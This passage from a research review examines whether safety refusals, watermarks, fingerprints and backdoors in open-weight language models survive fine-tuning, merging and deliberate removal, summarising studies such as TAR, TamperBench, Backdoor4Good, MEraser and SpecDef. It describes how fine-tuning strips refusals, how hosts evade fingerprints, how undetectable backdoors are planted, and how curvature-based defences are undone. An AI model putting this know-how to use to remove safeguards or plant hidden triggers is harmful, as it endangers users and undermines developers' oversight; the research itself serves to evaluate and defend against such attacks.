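Much of the knowledge was still in the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on text that TAR had been designed to leave unaffected, accuracy on hazardous biology largely returned. Suppressed knowledge returned in a similar way after training on Wikipedia in *Deep Ignorance*. Tamirisa and colleagues had found almost no recovery after fine-tuning on economics, but they used a much lower learning rate and different data.

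Averaging the results of the original attacks had also hidden a weakness against LoRA. The two attacks that used LoRA largely defeated the safeguard, but they were only two of the 28, and 20 of the 28 used the same data with different settings. Broader tests also found more damage to the model than the paper had reported. The updated version of TAR reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 74% to 5% and made the model give garbled answers to harmless biology questions. The model also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, 19% instead of 4% on one test.

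### TamperBench

A single re-evaluation might happen to test an unusually weak safeguard. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026, applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of which have added defences. The attacks range from fine-tuning on harmless data to altering the model's internal signals. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's general ability.

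TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without a defence. But the defended model's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test was about 18% before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. TamperBench is also somewhat unfavourable to TAR because it measures refusal, for which Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed only a small improvement.

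Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, to three models. On both chat models, four defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's score. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, which is close to useless, yet the tampered models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With settings tuned to this attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut a Llama chat model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. When the same tuned defences faced the full-strength attack, harmfulness scores were still at least 0.82. The defences may therefore be useful where harmful examples slip into an otherwise ordinary dataset, but they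 don't stop someone who sets out to remove refusals.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple methods involving no training can also defeat defences built against fine-tuning.

Another framework, *TamperTest*, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after it. This would help distinguish a safeguard that delays an attack from one that only makes some runs collapse.

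### Why merges are easier to anticipate than attackers

A merge with a given model is described by one number, the share t, so training can sample its whole range. But in a fine-tuning attack, the attacker can choose the dataset, the order of examples, the optimiser, the learning rate and the length. TAR's protection was so specific that a new random seed could defeat it just by reordering the same examples.

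The change that Scharff and colleagues simulated was also usually harsher than the real ones. When the watermarked weights made up the same share of the merged model, merging with the unwatermarked model left a weaker watermark than a more realistic chain of merges in 93% of the settings they compared. The exceptions involved mathematics. The pattern did not hold for the TIES merging method, but TIES did little damage to the watermark anyway. Developers of safeguards cannot simulate one attack that stands in for all others, because a longer or different attack may always do more damage than the ones they simulated.

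Tamirisa and colleagues could sometimes repair a weakness in TAR once they knew of it. One two-stage attack raised an earlier version's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 58.7%. After they added a short form of that attack to the training, accuracy reached only 29.7% under the full-length attack. They take this as a sign that developers can patch such weaknesses one by one. It also means that the protection depended on developers having thought of the attack, and they cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

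Mathematically, too, training before release should influence the result of a merge more dependably than the result of fine-tuning. After a merge, a fraction 1 − t of any adjustment to the released weights always remains. In fine-tuning, the influence of the starting point can shrink with every step. In the direction considered earlier, where 4% was left after 64 steps, practically nothing would be left after 500. A merge also goes to a point that the formula fixes in advance, whereas fine-tuning computes a new direction at each step from the current weights, so blocking one path to the lost behaviour may leave others open.

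Some of the contrast, however, comes from how researchers test the two properties. They measure how often the watermark is detected after merges that ordinary users might make, whereas for safeguards they often report the worst outcome of a deliberate search. The merge-trained watermark would also look fragile if judged by its worst case, since someone who wanted to remove it could merge in a very large share of the unwatermarked model or fine-tune instead.

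## What a secret trigger adds in fingerprints, backdoors and safety locks

One way to make a property last is to train against simulated changes, and another is to hide the input that activates it. Model owners, attackers and providers of hosted models have all used the second method, tying a fixed response to a secret input.

### A backdoor as proof of ownership

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a backdoor to mark image classifiers. They gave 100 abstract images random labels and trained the network on them along with ordinary photographs. On a dataset with ten classes, an unmarked network gave the assigned label for 7% of the abstract images, about as many as by guessing. Marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100, and were no less accurate than unmarked ones on ordinary photographs.

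To check a suspected copy, the owner feeds it the images and counts how many of its labels match the planted ones. The owner must have published a commitment beforehand, which is a cryptographic record of the images and labels that nobody else can read and the owner cannot later change. Without it, anyone could look for images that a model happens to label oddly and claim to have planted them.

Adi and colleagues require the backdoor to be hard to remove "unless one has knowledge of the trigger set". Without that knowledge, removing it should take as long as training an equally accurate network from an arbitrary starting point. Their security proof assumes this property, so they tested it by fine-tuning backdoored networks with as much data as the original training had used. Networks trained with the backdoor from the start kept it under all four kinds of fine-tuning. A backdoor added to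 a finished network was sometimes less durable. On a dataset with 100 classes, much of it disappeared when the team replaced the output layer and retrained every layer.

The exception for people who know the trigger matters in practice because the basic ownership check reveals the trigger images, and anyone who sees them can retrain the network to label them differently. An owner can plant several sets of images and reveal one set at a time, but planting too many reduces the network's accuracy.

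### Refusal behind a secret prompt

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, but keep the weights on their own servers. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for this setting. The provider takes 11 harmful questions with safe answers, puts the same secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each question, and mixes these examples into the customer's data. After fine-tuning, the provider adds the secret prompt, which customers never see, to every request, harmful or not.

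The team simulated a customer uploading 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful test questions the model did not refuse.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| Harmful examples and 11 ordinary safe ones | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| Harmful examples and 11 safe ones with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

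A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases. This test is crude, but the models ranked in the same order when GPT-4 rated harmfulness.

The prompt worked only when combined with the training. When Wang and colleagues left the prompt out at test time, the share for the protected Llama model rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the prompt to the model trained on ordinary safe examples barely changed the share, which fell from 34.9% to 33.1%.

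The gradient account of fine-tuning may explain this. Without the secret prompt, the safe and harmful examples pair similar questions with opposite kinds of answer, so they pull the same weights in opposite directions, and the 100 harmful examples outnumber the 11 safe ones. The prompt makes the inputs different enough for the model to fit both. A more distinctive prompt should then work better, and results did improve with prompt length up to about 150 tokens. With each of two prompts written in ordinary language, the model failed to refuse about 7% to 8% of questions.

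The secret prompt's advantage was smaller when harmful examples were a small part of the data. With 100 harmful examples among 1,000 dialogue summaries, Llama failed to refuse 72% of questions when it had no defence, 22.6% with ordinary safe examples and 10.6% with the secret prompt.

In all these tests, the model learned to link the prompt to refusal in the same training run as it learned the harmful answers. The results therefore show that a model can learn to refuse while also training on contrary data, but not that a lock already in the weights would survive later training.

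### Triggers that have to outlast later training

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case by training four chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights to respond to secret triggers in the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before a conversation. Depending on the version, the trigger made the model refuse harmful requests, adopt a polite style, give medical answers it otherwise withheld, or name its owner. Each version learned from 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. On average, the behaviour appeared in 97% of tests with the trigger and in under 2% without it. The lowest rate with the trigger was 82%, for the medical lock on Gemma 2 9B.

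Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the Dolly instructions or on code. The triggers mostly kept working after Dolly but sometimes weakened after code, and in some models the refusal trigger was more fragile than the others. When a trigger weakened, the usual error was that the behaviour failed to appear; it seldom appeared at the wrong time.

This differs from text watermarks, which weakened most when the new data resembled the text on which the model had learned them. A likely reason is that half of the examples used to plant the triggers already showed ordinary behaviour without a trigger. Dolly mostly contains more examples of that behaviour, so training on it should change the model little. Li and colleagues also stress the system prompt, having found triggers least durable when the later data contained strong or competing system instructions.

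Triggers can also interfere with one another. When each model contained all four triggers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B still responded to each one almost every time, but Gemma's medical lock became much less reliable.

A low activation rate without the trigger prevents false matches in a fingerprint, but it is a serious weakness for refusal. The near-zero rates imply that these models almost never refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In one published example, the model without its trigger goes along with a request for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras. If later training weakens such a trigger, the model may have little ordinary refusal to fall back on.

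### Rare inputs and ordinary fine-tuning

In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly edited the weights of language models to give each one ten fingerprints. Each fingerprint pairs a short secret phrase with an answer the model would not normally give. The team then fine-tuned four models for three epochs on each of three instruction datasets, without trying to remove the fingerprints. The table shows how often a secret phrase still produced its answer, averaged over models and datasets, for *FPEdit* and three other fingerprinting methods.

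| Fingerprint | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPEdit | 100% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Instructional Fingerprint | 93.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| UTF (rarely trained tokens) | 89.5% | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on phrase-and-answer pairs | 72.8% | 78.0% | 74.3% |

The paper describes fingerprints taught by ordinary fine-tuning as fragile, but the models in the last row kept everything they had learned. They had never learned all of their fingerprints.

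How the edit works may explain its persistence. It changes a weight matrix W by an amount Δ, chosen so that the internal signal from the secret phrase produces the desired output. A further condition keeps Δ from responding to signals that ordinary text produces, which the team estimates from a large sample. Δ therefore acts almost entirely along directions u that ordinary text does not use. One step of later training on a token with signal x changes the layer's response along u by

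−ηδ(x · u)

where δ is again the slope of the loss in the layer's output. For ordinary text, x · u is close to zero, so training hardly touches what the edit stored. Changes in other layers can still alter the signal that reaches it. The same reasoning might explain the directly edited backdoor that kept its modest success rate through two rounds of fine-tuning.

This protection does not extend to merging, because merging shrinks the whole edit, whatever its direction. When *FPEdit* merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 7B with the chat version, the fingerprint phrases worked 99% of the time when the chat model made up 20% of the merge, but only 58% of the time when it made up 30%.

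*PREE* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar editing method and reported less favourable results with LoRA. On Qwen2.5 7B, its fingerprints worked 98% of the time before fine-tuning and at least 97% afterwards, but on Llama 3 8B the rate fell from 92% to between 51% and 64%. In the same tests, Instructional Fingerprint fell from 100% to zero on Llama 3, whereas *FPEdit* reported 100% for it after LoRA on the instruction-trained version of that model. Yue and colleagues used their own implementation and trained until the loss stopped falling, so both figures may be correct for their settings. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

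The fingerprints that *FPEdit* put in Llama 2 7B still worked at least 99% of the time after full fine-tuning on either Dolly or a version of Alpaca. Qi and colleagues found that a single epoch on either Alpaca or Dolly weakened refusal in the chat version of the same model. Nobody was trying to remove the fingerprints or the refusal, so the trigger's secrecy cannot explain the difference. A published trigger would have survived just as well if it stayed rare in the training data. Refusal is more vulnerable because the requests that activate it look much like ordinary instructions.

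### Removing a property without knowing its trigger

Secrecy starts to matter when someone tries to remove the property. Someone who knows the trigger can choose training data that affect the property and test whether it has disappeared.

Some research, such as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can watch the behaviour it causes. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the trigger helps. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, each with a trigger of three uncommon words. To remove one, they trained the model for 20 steps on about 20,000 passages of web text, of which 1% (about 200) contained the backdoor's trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. This suppressed the backdoor, while a control run on web text without any triggers left the attack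 success rates unchanged.

Longer training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. Knowing the trigger made removal faster and more certain, but someone trying to remove the backdoor could make progress without it.

Knowing a different backdoor's trigger sometimes helps to remove a backdoor too. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the text to upper or lower case. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that an attacker's unknown backdoor would also disappear. But all their triggers were strings of three odd words, and the models may simply have learned to ignore such strings.

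The team explains the transfer by comparing what each removal changes inside the model. For removal i, let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average distance by which it shifts the output of component ℓ on inputs with a given trigger. The difference between two removals is then

Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

summed over all components. When this difference was small, removing one backdoor usually suppressed the other. The rank correlation between the difference and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The measure compares how far each component moves and ignores the direction, so two quite different changes could get a score of zero. The correlation may also be partly built in, because any training that stops a backdoor has to change how the model processes its trigger.

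The exceptions were two backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They mostly survived when the other kinds were removed. Many fingerprints work the same way, so they may be harder to remove by accident than backdoors that change a general feature of the text.

Fingerprints with secret triggers can be deliberately removed. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed three kinds of fingerprint from three models of about 7 billion weights. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, they reduced the success rate of the secret queries from 100% to zero in all nine cases. The method used no knowledge of the triggers, the expected answers or the layers that stored them. After the removal of one kind, Instructional Fingerprint, the models predicted ordinary text noticeably worse than before. In the other six cases they predicted it better.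 The tests did not include fingerprints written by direct editing.

For comparison, 100 harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals from Llama 2 7B Chat in the experiments with the secret prompt. These studies were not designed to be compared, but they suggest that removal without knowing the trigger took less than ten times as much data. A difference of that size does not explain why one property would survive a determined attempt to remove it and another would not.

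Not knowing the trigger has a larger effect on whether removers can tell if they succeeded. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, it would answer five in a row by chance only about three times in ten million, so five requests are enough to tell whether refusal has weakened. A remover looking for an unknown three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 30,000 would have 27 trillion possibilities to test, which would take more than 800 years at 1,000 a second. Zhang and colleagues could report a success rate of zero because they knew the triggers.

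A remover can still judge a removal method by how well it worked on other models marked in the same way, since the schemes are public and only the triggers are secret. If the method works on nine schemes out of ten and the remover has no idea which one the owner used, the fingerprint has a 10% chance of surviving. Someone removing refusals doesn't face this risk, because they can keep training until the model complies.

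The secret prompt for hosted models has only one of the two advantages. A customer can test for refusal at any time, because the provider adds the prompt to every request, but cannot include the prompt in the uploaded examples. On Llama, the secret prompt cut the share of questions the model did not refuse from 34.9% to 3.6%, so keeping the trigger out of an attacker's data can protect a property even when the attacker can measure it freely. But the simulated customer did not adapt to the defence, so the figures do not measure how well it would hold against repeated attempts.

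### Evading a fingerprint without removing it

A company that runs a copied model as a service can avoid identification without changing the weights, by interfering with how the service handles questions and answers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes against such a host, which knew how each scheme worked but not its secrets. Eight of them, including FPEdit and Instructional Fingerprint, failed on 100% of the owner's queries, and the other two failed on 94% and 65%. Completely evading Instructional Fingerprint reduced the model's usefulness on standard tests by less than 5%.

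These figures do not measure persistence, because the fingerprint may still be intact in the weights. An owner who obtained the weights could find it by running the model directly. A scheme can therefore keep 98% of its fingerprints through fine-tuning and still fail every check the owner makes through the copier's service.

For many fingerprints, the training that helps them survive fine-tuning also makes them easier to detect. Fine-tuning is less likely to erase an answer that the model has memorised thoroughly, but thorough memorisation also makes the model unusually confident when it gives that answer, and a host can detect this confidence. Nasery and colleagues point out that training the fingerprint less firmly to avoid detection makes it easier to erase. Strongly trained backdoors also lasted longer in coding agents, so they may be detectable in the same way.

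A fingerprint query also passes through the suspected host's servers, where an unusual query stands out. The phrases in *FPEdit* were about as predictable as ordinary user questions, while the other fingerprints it examined used far less natural text. Natural wording did not prevent evasion in the later tests, because the host could act on the model's answers instead of the queries.

### Who supplies the trigger

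The owner of a fingerprint sends the trigger as an ordinary user of the suspected service. An attacker can place a backdoor's trigger in a document or code that the model will read. Neither needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. With a prompt that activates refusal, however, the person running the model has to cooperate by adding the prompt to every request.

The prompt therefore protects a hosted model but not a downloaded one. Someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers can leave the prompt out without knowing what it is, much as they can switch off a watermark that the surrounding software adds. Without its prompt, the protected Llama model failed to refuse 26.2% of harmful questions, eight times the rate before fine-tuning, and the refusal versions in *Backdoor4Good* were worse. Even on a hosted model, the protection depends on keeping the prompt private. Wang and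 colleagues chose random tokens partly because a customer who guessed the prompt could use it to break the link between the prompt and refusal.

Reversing the arrangement would remove the need for cooperation. For example, the medical lock in *Backdoor4Good* makes the model withhold personal medical answers unless the trigger is present, so someone with the weights but not the trigger gets the cautious reply. But withholding is then the model's ordinary behaviour, and it has the same weaknesses as refusal because any fine-tuning data can affect it and anyone can test it with a single question. Li and colleagues measured whether the trigger still unlocked the answers after further training, but not whether the model had begun to give them without it.

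## What has been proved about survival and removal

Experiments show whether a property survived the changes someone tried. A proof can also cover changes nobody has tried, but it cannot cover every change, because an attacker with enough computing power can discard the weights and train a new model. Each theorem therefore assumes some limit on the attacker, such as what the attacker knows, how far the weights may move or which training rule the attacker uses. Whether a result about one property carries over to another depends mostly on whether the same limit makes sense for the second property.

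### A watermark hidden in random noise

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proved a guarantee for the kind of noise watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues tested under the name Unremovable. The watermark adds noise with standard deviation σ to each token's bias, the fixed part of its score in the model's last layer. The secret key is the list of noise values.

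Let Δ be the vector of noise values, one for each of n tokens, and let u be the attacker's later change to the biases. A detector with access to the weights subtracts the original biases and takes the inner product of what remains with the key:

(Δ + u) · Δ = ‖Δ‖² + u · Δ

The first term is about σ²n. To remove the watermark, the attacker has to make the second term about as large and negative, which means moving against Δ. The theorem assumes that the attacker doesn't know the direction of Δ and, given the watermarked biases, can only treat each original bias as normally distributed around its watermarked value with standard deviation σ. For any u that the attacker picks, u · Δ then has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖u‖, so only a very long u is likely to remove the watermark.

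With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the noise has a length of about σ√50,000, or 224σ. Even an attacker lucky enough to land 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, which happens about once in two thousand tries, needs a change u of length 50,000σ/3.3, or about 15,000σ. That is 68 times the length of the change that added the watermark, and the ratio grows almost as fast as √n, where n is the vocabulary size. Christ and colleagues measure the loss of quality by distance from the original biases, so a change of this size counts as ruining the model.

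A further theorem covers detection from text, where the detector adds up the noise values of the distinct tokens it finds. The theorem assumes that the attacker changes only the biases, that the text contains enough distinct tokens, and that the model often has several continuations that are about equally likely. It guarantees that the detector misses at most a fraction exp(−σ⁴T) of texts, where T is the number of distinct tokens, so the guarantee is weak for short texts. When σ is 0.3 and a text has 100 distinct tokens, the limit is 44%, and most replies in the experiments had fewer than 100.

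In those experiments, the attacker added more random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B, an open-weight model. When this noise was as strong as the watermark, the detector still caught more than 80% of replies for any σ of at least 0.6. When the noise was twice as strong as the watermark and σ was 1, the quality score fell to zero, from about 60 out of 100 for the unwatermarked model, and the detector still caught at least half of the replies.

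An attacker who adds random noise knows nothing about Δ, but one who fine-tunes on ordinary text has some information about it, because token frequencies in the text reveal which biases are probably too high. The theorem is therefore compatible with Unremovable's rapid decline under full fine-tuning on web text. That training used information the theorem assumes the attacker lacks, and it also changed other layers. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who could succeed by changing other layers could also learn to succeed by changing the biases alone, but they leave the proof to future work.

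Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because adding the same large number to every output bias moves the model a long way without changing its probabilities.

The argument does not apply to refusal, because anyone with a list of harmful requests can compute which way to move the weights to remove it. It comes closer to applying to a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because someone cleaning the model cannot compute that direction. But the proof relies on a detector whose score is an inner product with the weights, and a backdoor's response does not have that form.

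### Why strong watermarks are impossible

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved an apparently opposite result, that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the output's quality. Their attacker rewrites the output and leaves the weights unchanged.

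The attacker must be able to judge whether one reply to a prompt is at least as good as another, and to make small random edits that preserve quality reasonably often. The attacker repeatedly edits the reply, keeping only the edits that do not lower its quality. The proof also requires this random walk to mix, meaning that after enough steps the current reply no longer depends on the original reply. It then does not depend on the secret key either, so the detector is no more likely to flag it than any other text.

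Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good replies and the detector, with its key, flags 10 of them. The watermarked model always gives one of the 10. A walk that is equally likely to end at any of the 1,000 has a 99% chance of ending outside the 10. A larger flagged set would be harder to leave, but it would also raise the false positive rate.

Mixing is the more demanding assumption. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the full theorem, which requires the walk to settle into a single long-run distribution at every quality level the attacker might start from. If the good replies formed separate groups with no path of small edits between them, the walk could not leave the group where it started. Zhang and colleagues respond that a watermark needs a large set of good replies to choose from, so a prompt with only one good answer, where the walk has nowhere to go, could not be watermarked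 either.

In tests on replies from Llama 2 7B, the attack lowered the average detection score of KGW, the green-list watermark, from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the cut-off for a false positive rate of 5%. The scores of two other watermarks fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. When GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack, its ratings favoured the originals only slightly, by an average of between 0.07 and 0.09 on a scale where 1 would mean always strongly preferring them.

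*CLUE-MARK* (2024), a paper on image watermarks, proves a related theorem without using a random walk. No watermark can have all four of these properties: its detector almost never flags unmarked images, its detector reliably flags marked ones, nobody can detect it without the key, and it survives every change that preserves quality. If nobody can detect the watermark without its key, an image marked with a different key is just as good as the original. The detector for the original key would then have to accept that image to be perfectly robust, but reject it to keep false alarms rare.

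The possibility and impossibility results are compatible because they assume attackers with different powers. Christ and colleagues' attacker can change only the biases and knows almost nothing about good text, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker can recognise good text and edit it freely. A watermark could satisfy the guarantee about biases and still disappear when someone rewrites the model's replies.

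An attacker could, in principle, make small random changes to the weights, keeping each one only if the model still did well on benchmarks. If this random walk eventually became equally likely to end at any good model, the final model would be independent of any secret key, so a watermark, a fingerprint or a backdoor with a random trigger would almost certainly be gone. But with billions of weights, reaching that point might take longer than training a new model. The argument doesn't apply to refusal, which has no secret key. The walk also wouldn't restore a missing skill, because a model can do well on ordinary tasks without it.

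### Certificates that hold up to a fixed distance

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) guarantees that a watermark survives any change to the weights shorter than a stated length r, whatever the attacker knows.

Their watermark uses trigger images with planted labels, like that of Adi and colleagues. Instead of testing the classifier itself, the owner makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights of each, and records how many trigger images each copy labels as planned. The final score is the median over the copies. Let h_p(θ) be the score that a share p of the copies fail to exceed, so that h with p = 50% is the median. Then, for every change Δθ shorter than r,

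h₅₀%(θ + Δθ) ≥ h_q(θ), with q = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original weights with noisy copies of the altered weights. If the original and altered weights are close compared with σ, the two distributions of copies overlap heavily, so an outcome that is rare in one cannot be common in the other. When r and σ are both 1, q is 16%. In that case, if 84% of the noisy copies of the original weights label at least half of the trigger images as planned, and the change to the weights is shorter than 1, at least half of the noisy copies of the altered weights will do the same.

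On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Bansal and colleagues could guarantee a median watermark accuracy of 100% for weight changes up to a length of 0.6, 51% up to 1, and 5% up to 1.2. Training the watermark lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise extended the guarantee to larger changes but lowered ordinary accuracy further.

Ordinary fine-tuning soon leaves this region. One pass through the data moved the weights by 2.9 at a low learning rate and by 19.9 at a rate ten times as high, so the guarantee lapsed within about a third of a pass at best. If no gradient is longer than G, plain gradient descent with learning rate η needs at least r/(ηG) steps to move a distance r. (The paper describes this as an upper bound on the number of steps, but it is a lower one.)

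Bansal and colleagues consider a guarantee meaningless for weight changes longer than 1.8, because a change that long can reduce the classifier to guessing. But fine-tuning moved the weights further than that, and the classifier still worked. An owner would want a guarantee that covers only the useful models at each distance, and this method cannot exclude the ones that no longer work.

The watermark often lasted much longer than the guarantee. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the median noisy copy still labelled 100% of the trigger images as planned. But the fine-tuned classifier, tested without noise, labelled only about 10% of them as planned, slightly fewer than a classifier with an ordinary watermark. An owner who can query a suspected copy only through a service would therefore have gained nothing over an ordinary watermark in this test.

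The proof extends beyond watermarks to any score that depends on the weights, including a backdoor's attack success rate, a model's refusal rate on harmful requests, or its accuracy on questions about a dangerous subject. Reversing the inequality in the argument gives an upper limit on that accuracy, so this is one of the few results that apply to both retention and exclusion.

For a large language model, however, the guarantee would cover only tiny changes to the weights. If a model with 7 billion weights could tolerate noise of 0.001 in each, the noise would have a total length of about 84, but the guarantee would hold only for changes with a total length of about 0.001. It would also describe the median noisy copy, not the noise-free model that someone seeking harmful answers would run.

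### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it, whatever loss the user trains on. The new network is roughly three times as large and one layer deeper.

The model contains three identical copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Suppose that the copies all output 1. Changing any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the votes become at worst 0, 1 and 1, and the majority is still 1. Each weight in the voting unit can also change somewhat without affecting the result. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero, and so is the gradient of any loss computed from the output. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged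 at any learning rate.

The theorem assumes units that output either 0 or 1. In such a network, a small change to almost any single weight already leaves the output unchanged, and the vote only removes the exceptions. The argument fails for language models, which use smooth units. A user would also notice that training had no effect and could remove two of the copies.

Since the construction freezes the whole network, it would preserve a watermark or a refusal as well as a backdoor, and it would stop the network from learning a skill it lacks. But the developer would have to build the model with units that modern language models do not have, and nobody could fine-tune the released model for any purpose.

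Another construction in the same paper is closer to a practical backdoor. It adds a component to the network that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, this component decides the output, and otherwise the original network does. In the paper's example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications, and the seller can get any application approved by altering a few of its least significant digits.

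A simpler version of the backdoor uses a fixed checksum instead of a signature. Each check passes with a probability of one half, so 128 independent checks would all pass by chance and activate the backdoor about once in 3 × 10³⁸ inputs. A signature also prevents someone who has seen many valid triggers from producing a new one.

The checking component outputs zero on inputs without a valid signature. In common designs its gradients on those inputs are also zero, so training on ordinary data does not change its weights. An approximate form of the same effect probably protects fingerprints written by direct editing. This reasoning does not apply to text watermarks or refusal, because they have no secret trigger.

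Even a backdoor is protected only under certain conditions. Someone who obtains a valid trigger can include it in the training data, which makes the gradients nonzero. Many optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, even when its gradient is zero. Anyone who inspects the network may also be able to find the checking component. Goldwasser and colleagues construct other backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read all the weights, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard, but they leave open whether those backdoors also survive further training.

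### Slowing an attacker down

A safeguard could make harmful training too slow to be worthwhile, even if it couldn't prevent such training permanently. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) works out the limits of this approach.

They start from the fact that high curvature in the training loss forces an attacker to use a low learning rate. Curvature is expensive to measure in a large model, so they relate it to the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Part of the Hessian is a product of three matrices, ABC, where B is one of the model's own weight matrices. The largest curvature is then at least

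(singular value of A) × (largest singular value of B) × (singular value of C) × cos φ₁ × cos φ₂

where φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the directions of the three matrices line up. Unless they are badly misaligned, raising the largest singular value of B raises the curvature.

A model with a single weight shows how a developer can use this. Let the output be w, with w equal to 1. Now insert two more factors,

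y = c · t · w

with t = 10,000 and c = 1/10,000. The output is the same as before. For a squared-error loss near its minimum, the largest curvature is about the sum of the squared slopes of y in each factor. It was 1 for the original model. It is now about 100 million, because a small change in c has 10,000 times its former effect. The highest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent falls from 2 to 0.00000002.

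The team's own defence, SpecDef, does this to a few layers of a language model. Benchmark scores hardly changed, even with a multiplier of a billion. With a high enough multiplier, Llama 3.1 8B broke down at every learning rate the team tried when retraining it on hazardous biology, and optimisers designed to cope with curvature did not prevent this. A multiplier that is too low can help the attacker. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning ended after an average of 33 steps, usually because the attack had succeeded, compared with 293 steps without the defence. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it would take away much of the value of an open-weight model.

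### Ten defences and five learning rates

For comparison, Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences against retraining on hazardous biology, counting the training steps until a model answered 60% of the test questions correctly. Nine of the defences were tested on Llama 3.1 8B, and the tenth was the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. At the lowest of five learning rates, seven of the nine kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps, and TAR kept it at 31%. At each of the three highest rates, all nine let the model reach 60% within an average of 90 steps or fewer. The filtered model stayed at 48% for 510 steps at one rate but passed 60% after about 126 steps at a rate three times as high.

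Some of the defences still had an effect. At the three highest rates, TAR lasted between 66 and 76 steps on average, compared with 10 to 20 for the undefended model. But the undefended model started with a higher score, 48% against TAR's 29%, and even 76 steps take very little computing. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would have reported that the safeguard was strong.

### Undoing the slowdown

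Rosati and colleagues then proved that their method has the same weakness. If the largest singular value in any layer of a model is M, an attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by adding at most k − 1 layers for each existing one, without changing what the model computes. For example, when M is 10,000 and k is 4, the largest value falls to 10, and a model with 32 layers would need at most 96 more.

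In the single-weight example, the attacker replaces t with four factors of 10 and c with four factors of 1/10. The output stays the same, but the largest curvature falls from 100 million to about 400, and learning rates up to about 0.005 become stable again.

The k an attacker needs grows much more slowly than the developer's multiplier, M. If the attacker wants to bring the kth root of M down to 10, the developer has to raise M from 10,000 to 100 million to make them use k = 8 instead of 4. An experiment with one protected layer followed this pattern. Training worked again after one added layer when the multiplier was 100,000, after two when it was a million, and after three when it was a billion. The roots in these cases were 316, 100 and 178. Training failed in two cases where the root was still 1,000.

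With every layer of a 360-million-weight model protected, undoing the defence required 4 to 10 times as many weights, depending on the multiplier. In the slowest case, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation might deter an amateur but would not stop a well-funded group.

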